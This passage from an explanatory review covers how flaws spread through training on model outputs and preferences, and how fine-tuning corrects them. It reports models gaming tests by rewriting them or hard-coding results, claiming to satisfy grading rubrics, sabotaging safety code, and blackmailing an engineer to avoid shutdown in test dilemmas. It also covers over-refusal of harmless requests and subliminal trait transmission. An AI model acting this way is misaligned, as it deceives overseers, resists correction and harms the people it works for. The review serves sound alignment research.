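The share of pairs that favored the word fell, which Hahm and colleagues describe as the preference data becoming less biased, but the number of such pairs increased. The pool always had fewer than ten pairs in which an answer without the word beat one with it. The new data mostly diluted the misleading pairs and supplied almost no evidence against the habit of using the word.

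Dilution can help even though pairs with the word in both answers do not directly affect the word's bonus. The reward model can learn from such pairs what else makes an answer good. It can then fit the older pairs using differences in quality, with a smaller bonus for the word. Hahm and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Quality probably fell because the starting policy produced few good answers without the word "AI". A reward model that no longer favored the word would therefore have few good answers to reinforce. An outside source of good answers without the word might avoid this problem, but the experiment did not include one.

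Pooling may also have delayed the correction by keeping the first round's misleading pairs. About 97% of the new pairs in the second round had the word in both answers, so a reward model trained only on the new pairs would have had little direct evidence in favor of the word. But it would also have had far less data, which was the disadvantage in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Hahm and colleagues did not try discarding the old pairs.

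Specialized reward models produced a similar trade-off in a single round. With InfoRM, which is designed to discard information irrelevant to the preference labels, at most 59% of the policy's answers contained the word, and the win rate against the initial policy reached 64%. With RRM, which adds pairs whose losing answer comes from a different prompt, the figures were 67% and 70%. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the win rate exceeded 90%, but every answer eventually contained the word.

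### Continuing or restarting DPO

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of continued training from the effect of the data. Their DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and four traits: superstitious optimism, a mystical and emotional tone, contempt for humanity, and a tendency to give risky financial advice. They first trained the model on 100 pairs in which the winning answer showed the trait and the losing answer came from the initial model.

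In each later round, the newest model wrote the winning answers and the initial model wrote the losing ones. The team used 40 to 160 pairs per round and values of β from 0.025 to 0.4. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 test questions.

When each round started from the previous round's checkpoint, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew substantially, in some runs until they could hardly become more extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and risky advice hardly increased. The scores stayed close to the initial model's in the early rounds. Roe and colleagues also saw reliable growth in superstitious optimism when the losing answers came from the model two rounds earlier.

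The growth in superstitious optimism mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model. The one exception used 600 pairs per round and a learning rate that did not decay. In that setup, superstitious optimism increased somewhat but stopped growing after the second round.

This experiment always treated the newest model's answers as the preferred ones, without a judge comparing them. It therefore shows what could happen if users always preferred the newest model, but not whether they would. Roe and colleagues suggest that users might reward sycophancy in this way. They also cite a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, which reported that DPO on a policy's own answers amplified length bias.

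The same construction makes it possible to calculate what complete training would do. Let π_new be the newest policy and π_0 the initial one. If one answer comes from each, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y₁ is the winning answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with log(π_new/π_0) as the reward. With unlimited data and training, DPO would therefore produce

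$$\pi_{\mathrm{next}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the newest policy differs from the initial policy only in showing the trait more often, with log-odds higher by d. If training continues from the newest policy and uses it as the reference, the difference from the initial policy grows to d(1 + 1/β), or 11d when β is 0.1. If training restarts from the initial policy, the difference becomes d/β, or 10d for the same β. Training to completion would therefore amplify the trait in both cases.

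The reinitialized runs probably stayed level because each was too short to get near this optimum. Reinitializing discards the small change from each round, which would otherwise accumulate. The exception with 600 pairs per round fits this explanation, since more training moves the model further in each round. Reinitialization may offer less protection in a pipeline that trains much longer on the same kind of preferences.

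Amplification also affected answer quality. GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the continued models as coherent, but in a representative run the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth round. In some runs with low β and many pairs, the answers became incoherent. A moderate increase in a trait could therefore pass ordinary quality checks, though an extreme one might be easy to notice.

Reinitialization worked less well for Hahm and colleagues because their initial policy already showed the behavior. The pooled pairs kept rewarding it, and PPO ran long enough for it to appear in most answers within one round. Reinitialization removes the weight changes from earlier rounds, but it cannot correct the initial policy or the labels.

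Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of DPO rounds that build directly on one another. They also propose adding SFT on a fixed, curated dataset between rounds, because the KL penalty may not prevent slow changes in behavior. None of the experiments with repeated preference training described here included SFT between rounds.

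## Experiments with fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs

In theory, SFT on an unselected sample of another model's answers reproduces each trait at the rate found in that sample. Experimental results mostly match this prediction. They also show that a habit too rare to notice after SFT can become dominant in later training, and that removing every visible example of a habit does not always prevent the next model from learning it.

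### Copying a trait for twenty generations

Roe and colleagues studied SFT as well as DPO, and for SFT they added hopelessness, sycophancy and pessimism about Nvidia's stock to the four traits from their DPO runs. They first fine-tuned an initial model on examples of a trait, in some runs fewer than 20. In one sycophantic example, a user announces a plan to replace all their books with rocks, and the answer begins, "Oh wow — what a genius move!" The resulting seed model then answered open-ended questions about personal dilemmas. The team trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers, had that copy answer questions, and repeated the cycle, so that only text passed from one generation to the next.

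With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the mystical tone stayed at about the same level from one generation to the next. With enough seed examples, it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

The trait persisted because each generation, starting from weights without it, learned it anew from its predecessor's answers. A developer who discarded a flawed model but kept its answers as training data would get the flaw back.

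A trait must also be copied accurately to last 20 cycles. Suppose each new model acquires a fraction λ of the amount by which its teacher exceeds the initial model on that trait. After k cycles, λ^k of the original excess remains. After 20 cycles, that is 12% if λ is 0.9 and 82% if λ is 0.99. Short training on little data probably gives a lower λ, which would explain why traits often decayed in the smaller runs.

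Chance also has more effect when datasets are small. Superstitious optimism grew strongly with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. If each model exactly matched the trait's frequency in its sample of n answers, chance errors would accumulate until every answer or none had the trait. If p is the share of answers with the trait, p(1−p) is zero at both extremes, and its expected value would be multiplied by 1 − 1/n each cycle. Over 20 cycles, it would fall by about half with 30 answers per cycle, but by only 2% with 1,000.

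Roe and colleagues tested how much amplification depended on chance by repeating runs in which it had occurred. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score out of 100 rose at least 15 points above the seed model's. When they kept the seed model and changed only the later random seeds, 43 of 170 repeats showed amplification. When they also retrained the seed model, one of 170 did.

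The second result may make amplification look rarer than it is. The team chose a number of seed examples close to a steep threshold. For hopelessness, 14 examples produced a score of about 5, 16 produced about 40, and 18 produced more than 80. A retrained seed model therefore often lacked the trait, which left later generations little to amplify.

Continuing from the previous checkpoint made little difference in SFT, unlike in DPO. In repeats of the hopelessness runs with the original seed model, the trait grew in 16 of the 30 runs that continued and in 20 of the 30 that started afresh. SFT only trains the model to imitate examples, while DPO also trains it away from rejected answers.

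The team also trained models on free-form documents to imitate, on a small scale, pretraining on web pages that earlier models wrote. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials. With Qwen3-32B, both the mystical tone and misaligned behavior grew when each cycle used 30 documents, but stayed level or decayed with 50. Some of these cases recurred with different batch sizes and learning rates, so they were less fragile than the amplification in chat training.

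Where traits did grow, the answers usually became less coherent. Amplifying optimism eventually produced strings of lucky emojis, and amplifying hopelessness produced repeated apologies. Sycophancy was a partial exception. The models fell into stock phrases of praise but still wrote fluent sentences, endorsing plans such as stopping medication or maxing out credit cards. A check for garbled text might therefore miss sycophancy, which resembles a known reward-model flaw more closely than the other traits do.

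These experiments used at most a few thousand examples per cycle and measured each trait with only 12 questions. The team chose prompts that gave the traits room to appear. They trained on the answers without selecting among them, whereas most developers filter generated text first.

### Rare examples that later training amplifies

A filter can let through bad examples that have little visible effect until the next stage of training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an arithmetic game. The model receives a set of numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using each number once. It writes its solution in one file, and a test in a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything.

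The teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes cheated, and those answers also passed. They made up 1.2% of the filtered data, or just under 190 examples.

The team fine-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families on this data for five passes, then trained them with GRPO on new problems. The models earned the reward by passing the test and meeting a small formatting requirement. A separate check, not used in training, recorded whether the arithmetic was correct.

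After SFT, the models almost never cheated. During RL, several learned to cheat within about 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems. Without SFT, that model had learned to solve more problems honestly under the same reward. Only two of the eight models tested, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat through RL alone.

Cheating rates that all look low after SFT can lead to very different numbers of cheating attempts during RL. RL training used up to 4,000 problems, with five passes and eight attempts per problem in each pass, for a total of up to 160,000 rollouts. If SFT left a cheating rate of 0.1%, a test on 1,000 problems would find about one case, but 160,000 rollouts would include about 160 even if the rate did not rise. At a rate of one in a million, they would probably include none. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so when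 seven honest attempts fail and one cheating attempt passes, training reinforces only the cheating attempt. Doubling the odds of cheating about 15 times is enough to raise the rate from 0.1% to 96%.

Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, while the rates for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B remained below 20%. To test whether the training data for such models had contained too little cheating, the team built datasets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. Llama 3.2 3B then reached about 80% with all three mixtures, though more slowly with the 5% one. With the 5% mixture, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at 40%. With the other two mixtures, both leveled off at roughly 45% to 52%.

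The Llama result suggests that the share of cheating examples matters more than their number. The 5% mixture contained only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the original dataset, yet it led to far more cheating. The original dataset also contained many more honest solutions, which may have taught the model to solve problems well enough that it had less to gain from cheating. The Qwen2.5-3B result is consistent with this explanation, since that model cheated on about 60% of problems after RL without any SFT.

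The examples may also have determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had gone through SFT, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with RL alone, always changed the target. The models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Cheating also spread beyond the game. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating, usually by hard-coding the expected results, rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages.

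The flawed reward in this experiment is a test suite, not a learned reward model. The test suite gives a cheating answer full marks, while a reward model that favors length or flattery typically adds a small bonus to long or flattering answers, whatever their quality. The experiment shows that SFT can give a model a habit that a later reward reinforces, but a flawed reward model might reinforce it much more slowly.

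A similar effect appeared when a language model supplied the reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small models to answer scientific questions, with Qwen3-32B as a judge grading the answers against a list of criteria called a rubric. A larger model that was shown the rubric first wrote example answers, and a small model learned from them by SFT without seeing the rubric. After 600 steps of RL, 75.2% of the small model's answers contained language such as "The response meets the rubric criteria." One answer that earned a perfect score included a statement that it was at least 7,000 words long and covered the full derivation.

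When the team regraded the flagged answers and told the judge to give no credit for such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model had instead been trained to match the larger model's next-token probabilities on answers it wrote itself. After the same RL, only 1.7% of its answers contained such language, and its score hardly changed. The teacher's answers are a plausible source of the habit because it wrote them to satisfy a rubric, but the two models also differed in how varied their answers were when RL began.

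The starting model can matter in the same way when a teacher's token probabilities serve as the reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a Qwen3-4B model that initially gave some severely repetitive answers. The teacher's scores favored long, incorrect answers of this kind, and training collapsed. Training did not collapse when it started from a model with cleaner answers.

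### Habits that return after suppression

A habit that SFT has apparently removed may also return during later training, even if that training is unrelated to it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to follow planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of correct reasoning that ignored the hint, and finally on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints. The table shows how often a hint changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one.

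| Stage | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After training to follow hints | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| After SFT on corrected answers | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| After unrelated reasoning training | 11.1% | 4.5% |

The rate barely changed in Qwen3-4B. It nearly doubled in GPT-OSS-20B but stayed well below the original model's 26.1%, so the increase could be a partial return to that model's ordinary susceptibility to hints, with no contribution from the training that instilled the habit. Giving the original model the same corrections and reasoning training would help test this explanation.

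A broader kind of misbehavior did not return in this way. Training on insecure code made GPT-OSS-20B give harmful answers to 29.5% of test prompts, and SFT on general safety examples reduced this to 3.8%. Subsequent training on unrelated reasoning data changed the rate very little, but more training on insecure code raised it to 14.8% after 18,000 examples.

### Removing the visible cases

The simplest remedy is to delete the bad examples before SFT. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating solution and repeated the same RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried. They could identify the cheating solutions because a few lines of code can check whether a solution is correct, but no such check exists for flattery or unnecessary length.

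A 2025 experiment with GPT-4o-mini shows that removing cheating answers from fine-tuning data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. Each coding problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special treatment, and it cheated in this way in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and inspected the resulting 146 examples by hand. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than it had before fine-tuning.

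None of the programs in the training data cheated, but the reasoning before them mentioned test cases in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. Cheating fell when the researchers trained on honest answers and kept the original instruction. Removing the instruction may have taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked.

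Whether the training increased or reduced cheating also depended on how much the model already cheated. The same filtered examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started at high rates. Every model still cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in.

In related work on production training, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, the models went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. Filtering out the episodes that contained cheating did not remove the later misalignment, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently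 reproduces, in an open-source environment, the link between cheating learned in RL and broader misalignment. This replication supports the account of how misalignment arises but does not test filtering.

The filtered episodes could pass on misalignment through reasoning that a reader would recognize as suspicious, or through statistical patterns that no reader would notice.

### Subliminal learning

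Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated the second possibility in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest, without the instruction to love owls. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning. Numbers from a misaligned teacher passed on misalignment in the same way.

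Their explanation assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument considers a teacher whose weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the model's outputs on some input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

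$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher's change whenever the two models' outputs on that input differ, and never moves away from it. This holds even if the input is a list of numbers and the teacher's change concerned owls. The argument establishes only the direction of the student's movement, so the transferred trait may be very weak. It also fails if the two models start from unrelated weights, because the same change then has a different effect on each. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models.

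Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trace the effect to individual examples. For a response r to a prompt p, they define a preference gap, which measures how much more likely the response is under the biased instruction than under neutral ones:

$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid \text{biased}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid \text{neutral}_k, p)$$

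This gap, averaged over the biased teacher's responses, is an average of KL divergences, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the responses at all. A single list of numbers may provide almost no evidence of the bias, but SFT trains on all the lists. If each were 0.01 nats more likely under the bias, 10,000 of them would together provide 100 nats of evidence.

Their measurements fit this account. The size of an example's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the change caused by one training step on it. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between gap and total change was 0.77 to 0.85.

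Shared weights now seem helpful but not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on number sequences from teachers with a favorite animal. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (points) |
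|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, though transfer is usually far weaker between different models than between copies of the same one. Some of the strongest cross-model transfer in Pythia came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so transfer may be weaker in ordinary pipelines.

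In some models, much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. These random sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A filter that inspects one example at a time could not detect this pattern, because each sequence looks normal.

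The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In their experiments on chat models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, transfer was strongest when the added matrices were of intermediate size and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The original rate was 8.9%.

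Tang and colleagues dispute the explanation because they found transfer in a 160-million-parameter model after training all its weights. The studies used different models and training settings, so both observations may be correct. Training all the weights may reduce the risk in some models, but a developer could not rely on it. Because the effect depends on the system prompt, an audit under one prompt could also miss a trait that appears under another.

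### Leftover reasoning or hidden traces

These explanations imply different results when another model trains on the same text. Suspicious reasoning should affect any model that can read it, whereas hidden traces should work best on a model closely related to the teacher. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, training on the filtered examples also led to more cheating in other OpenAI models than training with the instruction left in. The researchers concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so hidden traces may have added to it.

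Tang and colleagues found that hidden traces can also pass between unrelated models, which weakens this test somewhat. A more direct test would be to remove the reasoning and train only on the honest programs. If cheating still increased, the reasoning could not be the whole explanation. Paraphrasing the examples would be less conclusive, because subliminal learning persisted after paraphrasing in studies cited by Askin and colleagues.

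Both explanations remain possible for the filtered episodes in MacDiarmid and colleagues' work. A model that has learned to cheat may write differently even when it solves a task honestly, and a filter that screens only for cheating would leave those differences in the data.

Hidden traces should matter most when a developer reuses a model's rollouts to train an earlier checkpoint of the same model, as in the Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 pipeline. They should matter less when the text comes from an unrelated model, as with the QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 answers in Olmo 3. But length, layout and flattery are visible in the text, so a model can learn them without hidden traces. The experiments on hidden traces mostly tested animal preferences or general misalignment, so they give little indication of how strongly a reward-model flaw would pass through text after a filter had removed all visible signs of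 it.

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on answers it writes itself and the teacher only scores their tokens, so filtering the teacher's text doesn't help. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed from teacher to student more strongly this way than through SFT, even with harmless prompts. With the same teacher, changing the training data changed how much misalignment the student acquired. The teacher determined which kinds of tasks the misalignment affected most.

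Developers can also limit how much the student changes during training, instead of filtering the data. Liu and colleagues measured how far the student had moved toward a trait and penalized movement beyond a set range. In a student trained on number sequences from a malicious teacher, the penalty reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The method works only for a trait the developer already suspects, because measuring the movement requires a prompt that produces the trait.

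## Experiments with fine-tuning on corrected examples

SFT can pass on a flaw because it reproduces the habits in its examples. For the same reason, a developer can use it to correct a flaw by choosing examples that contradict the flaw. In experiments, this usually works on prompts that resemble the training data, but less reliably on others. A habit that has disappeared from a model's answers may also still be present in its weights.

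### Sycophancy

In an early demonstration, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) reduced sycophancy in Google's Flan-PaLM models, which have 8 to 540 billion parameters (*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*). Instruction tuning, a form of SFT on many kinds of tasks, had worsened the problem by making the 8-billion-parameter model repeat users' opinions 26% more often than its base model did.

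The team turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, a user who claimed to be a linguistics professor agreed or disagreed with the claim. The example answer was correct regardless of the user's opinion.

A small model shows why this works. Let k be 1 if the policy would judge the claim true on its own and −1 if it would judge it false, and let u be 1 if the user agrees with the claim and −1 if not. Suppose the policy's answer depends on both:

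$$\text{log-odds}(\text{agree}) = a\,k + c\,u$$

With a = 2 and c = 3, if the user endorses a claim that the policy would otherwise reject, the policy accepts it 73% of the time. If the policy's own judgment is correct, an example in which the user is wrong pushes c down with strength 1 − σ(a − c), or 0.73, while an example in which the user is right pushes c up with strength 1 − σ(a + c), or 0.007. Almost all the correction therefore comes from examples in which the user is wrong. Examples in which the user is right matter later, because they stop c from going below zero, where the policy would start to contradict users for no reason.

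The argument doesn't hold for claims the policy can't judge, because neither k nor u reliably matches the correct answer. Training on these claims weakens the policy's use of both and teaches it to guess. Wei and colleagues therefore asked each model about the claims without any user opinion and removed the ones it got wrong. When they skipped this step, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on a later test.

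Fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps on data filtered from an initial 100,000 examples, with one part of the original instruction data mixed in for every five parts of new data. The models then matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. The new data contained no such questions, so the correction generalized beyond the examples used to teach it. But in the smallest model, it reversed less than half of the increase in agreement with users that instruction tuning had caused.

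The results were stronger on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before fine-tuning, all the models tended to accept these when the user did. Afterward, the larger models rejected nearly all of them, although the training data had included no mathematics. The smallest model instead accepted every false sum, possibly because it had passed the filter by guessing. Scores on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

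Wei and colleagues tested only false sums, because the models could not reliably recognize true ones even without a user's opinion. A model that had learned to contradict the user would therefore also have passed the test. The researchers used a single prompt format, so the results do not show whether the correction works in ordinary conversation.

Later projects automated the search for corrections. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that designs safety fine-tuning with little human help. The paper reports lower failure rates on sycophancy and political bias, among other problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tested corrections for ten kinds of failure. For sycophancy, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B and trained it for about 30 minutes per attempt.

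The agents could not use answers from a larger model. According to Anthropic's summary, 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. To get cleaner examples, the agents adjusted the model's internal activations while it wrote, steering it away from sycophancy. Training on these selected answers is rejection sampling directed against a trait, and it leaves the model's other habits in the training text, so a model that pads its answers would keep learning from padded ones.

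Chen and colleagues scored each method on several benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on the benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. For all ten failures, the best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, so the winning score is partly luck, but testing on the unseen benchmark gives some protection against this.

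The check for side effects was narrower. The evaluator rejected a method if the model clearly got worse at academic questions, grade-school math or following precise instructions. Few prompts in those tests sound dangerous, so a model that had begun to refuse harmless requests could still have passed.

Anthropic also reports a trial on a much stronger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had skipped most of the usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 developed a correction for it in 60 hours. Fine-tuning on just over 2,000 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a correction can be small if its examples are well chosen. Anthropic did not test whether this correction would last through extensive RL on other tasks, which the checkpoint would undergo in a real pipeline.

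### Length and formatting

A policy's answer length depends on its probability of stopping after each sentence. If that probability is 10%, its answers average ten sentences. Training on answers that average four sentences would raise it to 25%. This change requires no new knowledge, so length and layout should be among the easier habits to correct.

The hard part is teaching the policy when to be brief. If every example is short, the policy can reach a low loss by stopping early on all prompts, including those that need a long explanation. A better set would pair simple questions with short answers and hard questions with long ones. Developers could also cut only the padding from the policy's own answers, which would shorten them while leaving most of the content unchanged.

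Long examples have a disproportionate influence in a short training run when the loss is averaged over tokens. If 90% of the examples have 100 tokens and 10% have 1,000, the long ones supply more than half of the tokens, and most of each early update comes from them. A developer who counted examples could therefore overestimate how much the data favored brevity. In the ideal case, the imbalance makes no difference, because the policy would still learn to stop after 100 tokens 90% of the time.

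SFT on plain or short answers offers little protection if the next reward favors the opposite. Later training quickly undid the plain style in the bold-text experiment by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues and in the self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Neither study measured the habit before SFT, so neither shows SFT removing an established habit.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Corrections for refusals are more likely to cause side effects, because harmless and harmful requests often use the same words. Suppose a policy's log-odds of refusing start at −3, rise by 4 if the prompt contains alarming words, and rise by another 2 if its purpose is harmful. Among prompts with alarming words, the policy then refuses 73% of the harmless ones and 95% of the harmful ones.

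Suppose a developer trains the policy only on helpful answers to the harmless prompts. None of these examples involves a harmful purpose, so they can lower the starting value and the weight on alarming words but cannot change the weight on harmful purpose. If their total falls by 4, the policy refuses only 5% of the harmless prompts, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts also drops from 95% to 27%. Adding refusals of similar-sounding harmful prompts lets training raise the weight on harmful purpose instead. For the same reason, Wei and colleagues needed users who were right as well as users who were wrong.

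In experiments by Shuieh and colleagues, SFT on "no answer" examples did far more damage when they made up most of the data than when they were a small minority. Declining to answer a question about a document differs from refusing a request for safety reasons, but both involve a short stock reply that fits many prompts, which probably makes it easy to overlearn.

Like audits of reward models, a fair test of fine-tuning to correct excessive refusals needs both safe and unsafe prompts. Otherwise, developers cannot tell whether the policy has learned to recognize harmless requests or has simply become more compliant. Similarly, when they correct excessive compliance, the policy may simply refuse more often, even when requests are harmless.

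### Correct actions and the reasons for them

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how far a correction spreads. They studied a different flaw, the tendency of Claude models to take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one test, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

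The team generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Although none of the transcripts showed the harmful action, its rate fell only to 15%.

By a rough calculation, the training signal may have been weak. If the transcripts came from the model itself, and it misbehaved in 22% of the new scenarios too, then discarding the bad ones would leave a distribution that differs from the model's ordinary output by −log 0.78, or 0.25 nats per transcript. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens each, so almost all of the text would be what the model would have written anyway.

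In another version, the model wrote its answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and act openly. The team removed the instruction before training. These answers usually explained why the harmful option was wrong, whereas the earlier answers often ignored that option.

| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
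| Similar dilemmas, model also explains its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In these conversations, a user asks for advice on a dilemma and the model takes no action itself, so the examples look much less like the test. Yet training on them produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the text.

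Training on advice improved the model's results on a separate automated audit of many types of misbehavior, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison of the two kinds of training is better evidence.

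Training on examples that resemble the test can therefore do some harm. It lowers the measured rate of the problem more than the rate elsewhere, which makes the test less useful for finding the problem. The same could happen if a developer corrected sycophancy with examples in the format of a sycophancy benchmark.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it. Part of their evidence comes from leaving out the final step in producing the training advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely better than with no training. However, rewriting may also have changed the tone, detail and recommendations of the answers. A stricter test would keep the recommendation fixed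 and vary only the explanation.

They also tried selecting transcripts with Anthropic's RLHF reward model, which gave worse results than an AI judge. They believe the reward model's scores did not accurately reflect proper behavior in these situations. Using a flawed reward model to choose corrective examples can therefore weaken the correction.

### Narrow corrections

According to Kutasov and colleagues, the original problem in Claude 4 was itself a case of narrow generalization. Most of the alignment training for those models was ordinary chat without software tools, and it did not carry over well to situations in which the model could act. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

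Lindsey (2026) reports the same pattern in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team works on the same models as Kutasov and colleagues, and published this assessment seven months after their more encouraging results. The two are compatible, since teaching a model the reasons behind a correction may help the correction generalize to more contexts, but not to all of them.

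One explanation is that a set of examples is consistent with many rules. An assistant that declines to flatter a user might be following a rule about honesty, a rule about linguistics professors or a preference for the word "disagree." In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models were trained on synthetic documents about their intended principles before alignment training. Two models could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on the documents.

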